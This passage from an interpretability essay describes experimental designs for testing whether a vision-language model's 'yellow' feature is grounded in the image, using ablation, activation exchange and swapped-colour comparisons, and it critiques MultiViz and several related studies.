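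Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found a similar gap during training. They read concepts from a VLM's activations by estimating how those activations affect the words it can produce. Concepts became readable early in training, but the model could not reliably select the one needed to answer a question until later. Early on, a researcher could find "yellow" in the activations even though the model could not reliably use it to answer a question about colour.

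### "The answer needs both inputs, so it rests on a grounded concept"

The rule that combines "what sport" with a visible racket needs both the question and the image, but it still gives the wrong answer to a question about a soccer field because it does not use the part of the image that the question is about.

Visualising the interaction makes this kind of failure easy to overlook. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, present a method that shows users which words and image regions interact, which features they activate, and how those features contribute to the answer. To find the interactions, MultiViz takes the derivative of the model's output f with respect to a word x₁, and then the derivative of the result with respect to each image region x₂:

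∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂

For the word "birds" in a question, the method highlights the birds in the photograph. The mixed derivative is zero if f is a sum of a text part and an image part. Liang and colleagues state that a non-zero value is both necessary and sufficient for an interaction, but this holds only for smooth functions. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂), a common building block of neural networks, is not a sum of two separate parts, yet its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists.

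They then tested whether the visualisations help people predict a model's answers. Three users per condition each looked at 20 examples from VQA v2 and guessed what LXMERT would answer. Users who saw only the importance of each word and region were right 55.0% of the time. Those who also saw the interactions were right 65.0% of the time, a gain of two questions per person, and those with the complete tool were right 81.7% of the time. On 100 examples, users with the complete tool were right 80% of the time. This result is useful, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. If the model answers "tennis" whenever it detects a racket, a user who sees the racket highlighted can correctly predict that answer.

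In another study, 15 users named the concepts that LXMERT's features represent. When they also saw other highlighted examples that activated the same feature, their average confidence rose from 1.74 to 4.50 out of 5, and agreement between them rose from 0.18 to 0.69. Liang and colleagues used these measures because, as they acknowledge, there are no correct names to compare with. But people can agree on "yellow" because all the examples show bananas, even if the feature responds to bananas rather than to the colour. Other checks found that MultiViz's output differs between examples and between models, which shows that it doesn't always draw the same picture, but it could still lead people to the wrong name. None of these evaluations tested whether the named feature tracked a change of colour in the image while the question stayed the same, or whether switching that feature off changed the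 answer.

In Liang and colleagues' debugging example, LXMERT got only 5.5% of questions right when either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". Users linked two of the five features most active on its errors to questions about colour. This led the researchers to a bug in the software that prepared the images, which had swapped the red and blue channels.

In one example from the MultiViz paper, LXMERT answers "blue" about something orange. The image's red and blue channels had been swapped before it reached the model, which turns orange into a shade of blue, so LXMERT may have read the colours it was given correctly. The paper instead places the fault at the prediction stage, after the model had perceived the image and related it to the question correctly. The highlighted regions and words were the right ones, but they couldn't show what colour the model had received.

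### A test for "yellow"

Changing the colour directly would have exposed this. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that seems to represent yellow. Before asking any questions about bananas, researchers should check on new examples that the feature responds to yellow objects when the text contains no colour word, and to the word "yellow" when there is no image. The main test then has four steps.

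1. Ask "What colour is the banana?" with a yellow banana, a blue banana, no image, and an unrelated photograph that contains nothing yellow, such as a grey road.
2. Each time, record the feature's activation z just before the answer, along with the margin m = log P(yellow) − log P(blue). Start every answer with the same words, "The banana is", so that a refusal doesn't make the comparison impossible.
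3. Repeat with "What colour is the balloon?" and a yellow balloon, a blue balloon, no image and the grey road.
4. Do the same with many other objects and colours, because a single banana picture may have peculiarities of its own.

Asking "What colour is the object?" about the banana pictures would not be enough for step 3, because the visible banana could bring back the expectation about its colour, just as a visible chicken suggested "two" in the leg-counting test.

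The way the image is left out can also affect a model's answer. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) uses text-only input for most models but a plain grey picture for Molmo-7B-D, which returns nothing without an image. If the question is about colour, a grey picture may suggest the answer "grey". Text-only input and a grey picture are also both unusual inputs, so the photograph of the road is a more ordinary comparison.

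The table gives illustrative values of z, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of feature.

| Question | Image | Text only | Image only | Both, added | Both, image overrides text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yellow banana | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Banana | Blue banana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Banana | None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Banana | Grey road | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Balloon | Yellow balloon | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
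| Balloon | Blue balloon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balloon | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balloon | Grey road | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The yellow banana, the most natural example to start with, barely distinguishes between the four features. The blue banana separates the text-only feature from the image-only one. To distinguish the last two columns, compare the blue banana with no image. In the "added" column, z is 0.4 both times. In the last column, the model falls back on its expectation when it has no image (0.6) and drops it when the banana is visibly blue (0.1). For the balloon, the same comparison gives no difference, so the combination

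(0.6 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.5

is not zero and the feature itself shows a cross-modal interaction. EMAP applies the same logic to a model's outputs.

Researchers have to compare the feature with the model's answer. If z stays at 0.8 for the blue banana while the model answers "blue", the feature may represent the usual colour of bananas, but it doesn't determine this answer. The comparison should cover several layers, because the colour the model favours can change between them. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT about "most" strawberries and showed it a blue one, the usual colour became more probable in the middle and late layers before the colour in the picture overtook it.

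Another test of grounding is to show the model a picture of a blue banana next to a yellow balloon and ask the colour of each in turn. A feature that responds to any yellow in the image will be active for both questions. It may be a good feature for yellow, but the model also needs something to connect the colour with the right object. Without that, it could answer "yellow" about the banana.

### Suppressing the feature

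These measurements still don't show whether the model uses the feature. To test this, remove the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1, from the activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The next step is to measure how far the margin m falls. A fall of 2 divides the odds of "yellow" against "blue" by about 7.4. The values below are again illustrative.

| What the model uses the feature for | Yellow banana | Banana question, no image | Yellow balloon |
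|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expectations from text | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence from the image | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The balloon question distinguishes a feature that carries only the textual expectation from one that the model also uses for evidence from the image. Both kinds of feature give the same two numbers when the banana question is asked with and without its image. The balloon question doesn't suggest yellow, so a fall on that question must involve evidence from the image.

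Removing any direction may disturb the model, so as a control, removing random directions that change the length of h by the same amount should leave the margin largely unchanged. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because other features may take over when this one is missing.

An exchange avoids some of these problems and comes closer to the definition of visual use. Run the model on the blue balloon, but set z to the value that it had for the yellow one. The share of the image's effect that passes through the feature is then

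(m with exchange − m for blue) / (m for yellow − m for blue)

If m is −4 for the blue balloon, +4 for the yellow one and −1 after the exchange, the share is 3/8. Lietzow and colleagues use a ratio of this form for attention heads. A share near zero would mean that the feature encodes the colour but the answer depends on something else.

### Published controls

Few studies apply such controls to individual features, and none appears to have run the whole design on one. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. In three families of VLM, they looked for features that changed when a language model learned to process images. When they changed the image but kept the text fixed, the selected features' average activation fell in every domain they studied, and they concluded that the features are grounded in the image. But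 a lower average shows only that the image contributes to the activation, and the rest could still come from the wording.

They also replaced the questions with neutral requests such as "Describe how the items are arranged." About 60% of the candidate features for spatial relations remained active, so the rest had apparently depended on the original wording. This test is much like replacing the banana with a balloon, although the neutral request still asks about arrangement.

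Finally, they removed features one at a time. In LLaVA-MORE, removing a feature linked to "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on a set of spatial statements, but by only 0.1 points on general VQA and 0.9 points on statements about non-spatial relations. This is good evidence of a specific effect, although each feature's spatial test set came from the examples that activated it most. Because these tests kept the image and didn't also remove the feature in a text-only condition, it's hard to tell whether the feature carries information from the image or learned patterns about which things are usually above others.

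Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, used features labelled from text to remove or replace objects in a VLM's perception of an image. This beat vision-only baselines by 35% for removal and 47% for replacement. This is strong evidence that text and images can share features that affect the output. However, they had trained the connector to map images into the space of the text features, so the result doesn't show that ordinary VLMs develop shared features.

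Other interventions act on something broader than a concept. Golovanevsky and colleagues subtracted activations for "most" questions from those for "this" questions and added the average difference to the model's activations. This switched 90–94% of the targeted colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. The same vector works for strawberries of any colour, so it affects which source the model relies on and can't be a feature for a specific colour such as yellow.

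Huang and Wang intervene on individual concepts and report that this can redirect answers that take several steps of reasoning. That is more convincing than raising the probability of "yellow" by adding a direction chosen for its effect on that word. Lietzow and colleagues recommend pairing each kind of question with each kind of image, to test whether the attention heads they study respond to the conflict itself, beyond the separate effects of question and image. The same design would be just as useful for testing features.

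### People also rely on expectations

This test seems to hold models to a standard that people meet, even though people also know that bananas are yellow. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) compared models with people using line drawings coloured in to varying degrees. When a drawing had no colour at all, four of the five VLMs tested still named a colour in 15–25% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the object's usual colour. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, and the 173 people never did. For plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models' answers were close to people's.

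When a fifth of the drawing had the object's usual colour, the VLMs mostly named that colour, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time. People's answers were much the same whether the colour was usual, unusual or on a plain shape. This shows that people can set their expectations aside when the question is about a visible colour. It doesn't show that expectations never mislead them, because the task was easy and they chose from three buttons, one labelled "white".

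The test also doesn't penalise a model for using expectations. A feature that follows the last column in the table of z values uses expectations whenever the image gives no evidence, much as a person with closed eyes can say what colour a banana probably is. That answer doesn't show that the person lacks a visual concept of yellow, and the same applies to a model. The problem arises when the banana is visibly blue but the feature still indicates yellow and the model still answers "yellow".

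### A concept may matter only in other tasks

The other objection is that a model might have a cross-modal concept that it doesn't use to answer the banana question. This is right, and experiments on models that produce both text and images support it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that a direction for motion blur, derived from images, influenced both kinds of output. A direction for camera height changed the images but affected text only when the model had to choose between given answers, so a test that relied on freely written text would have missed the effect on text.

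A negative result therefore applies only to one feature, one set of layers and one kind of task. It does not show that the model has no cross-modal concept of yellow. But anyone who claims that the model uses the concept elsewhere has to name the task. For instance, a model might answer a question about a banana without using its yellow feature, yet still use that feature to pick out every yellow object in a crowded picture. Researchers can test that claim by making the same changes to image and wording, and by suppressing the feature during the search.
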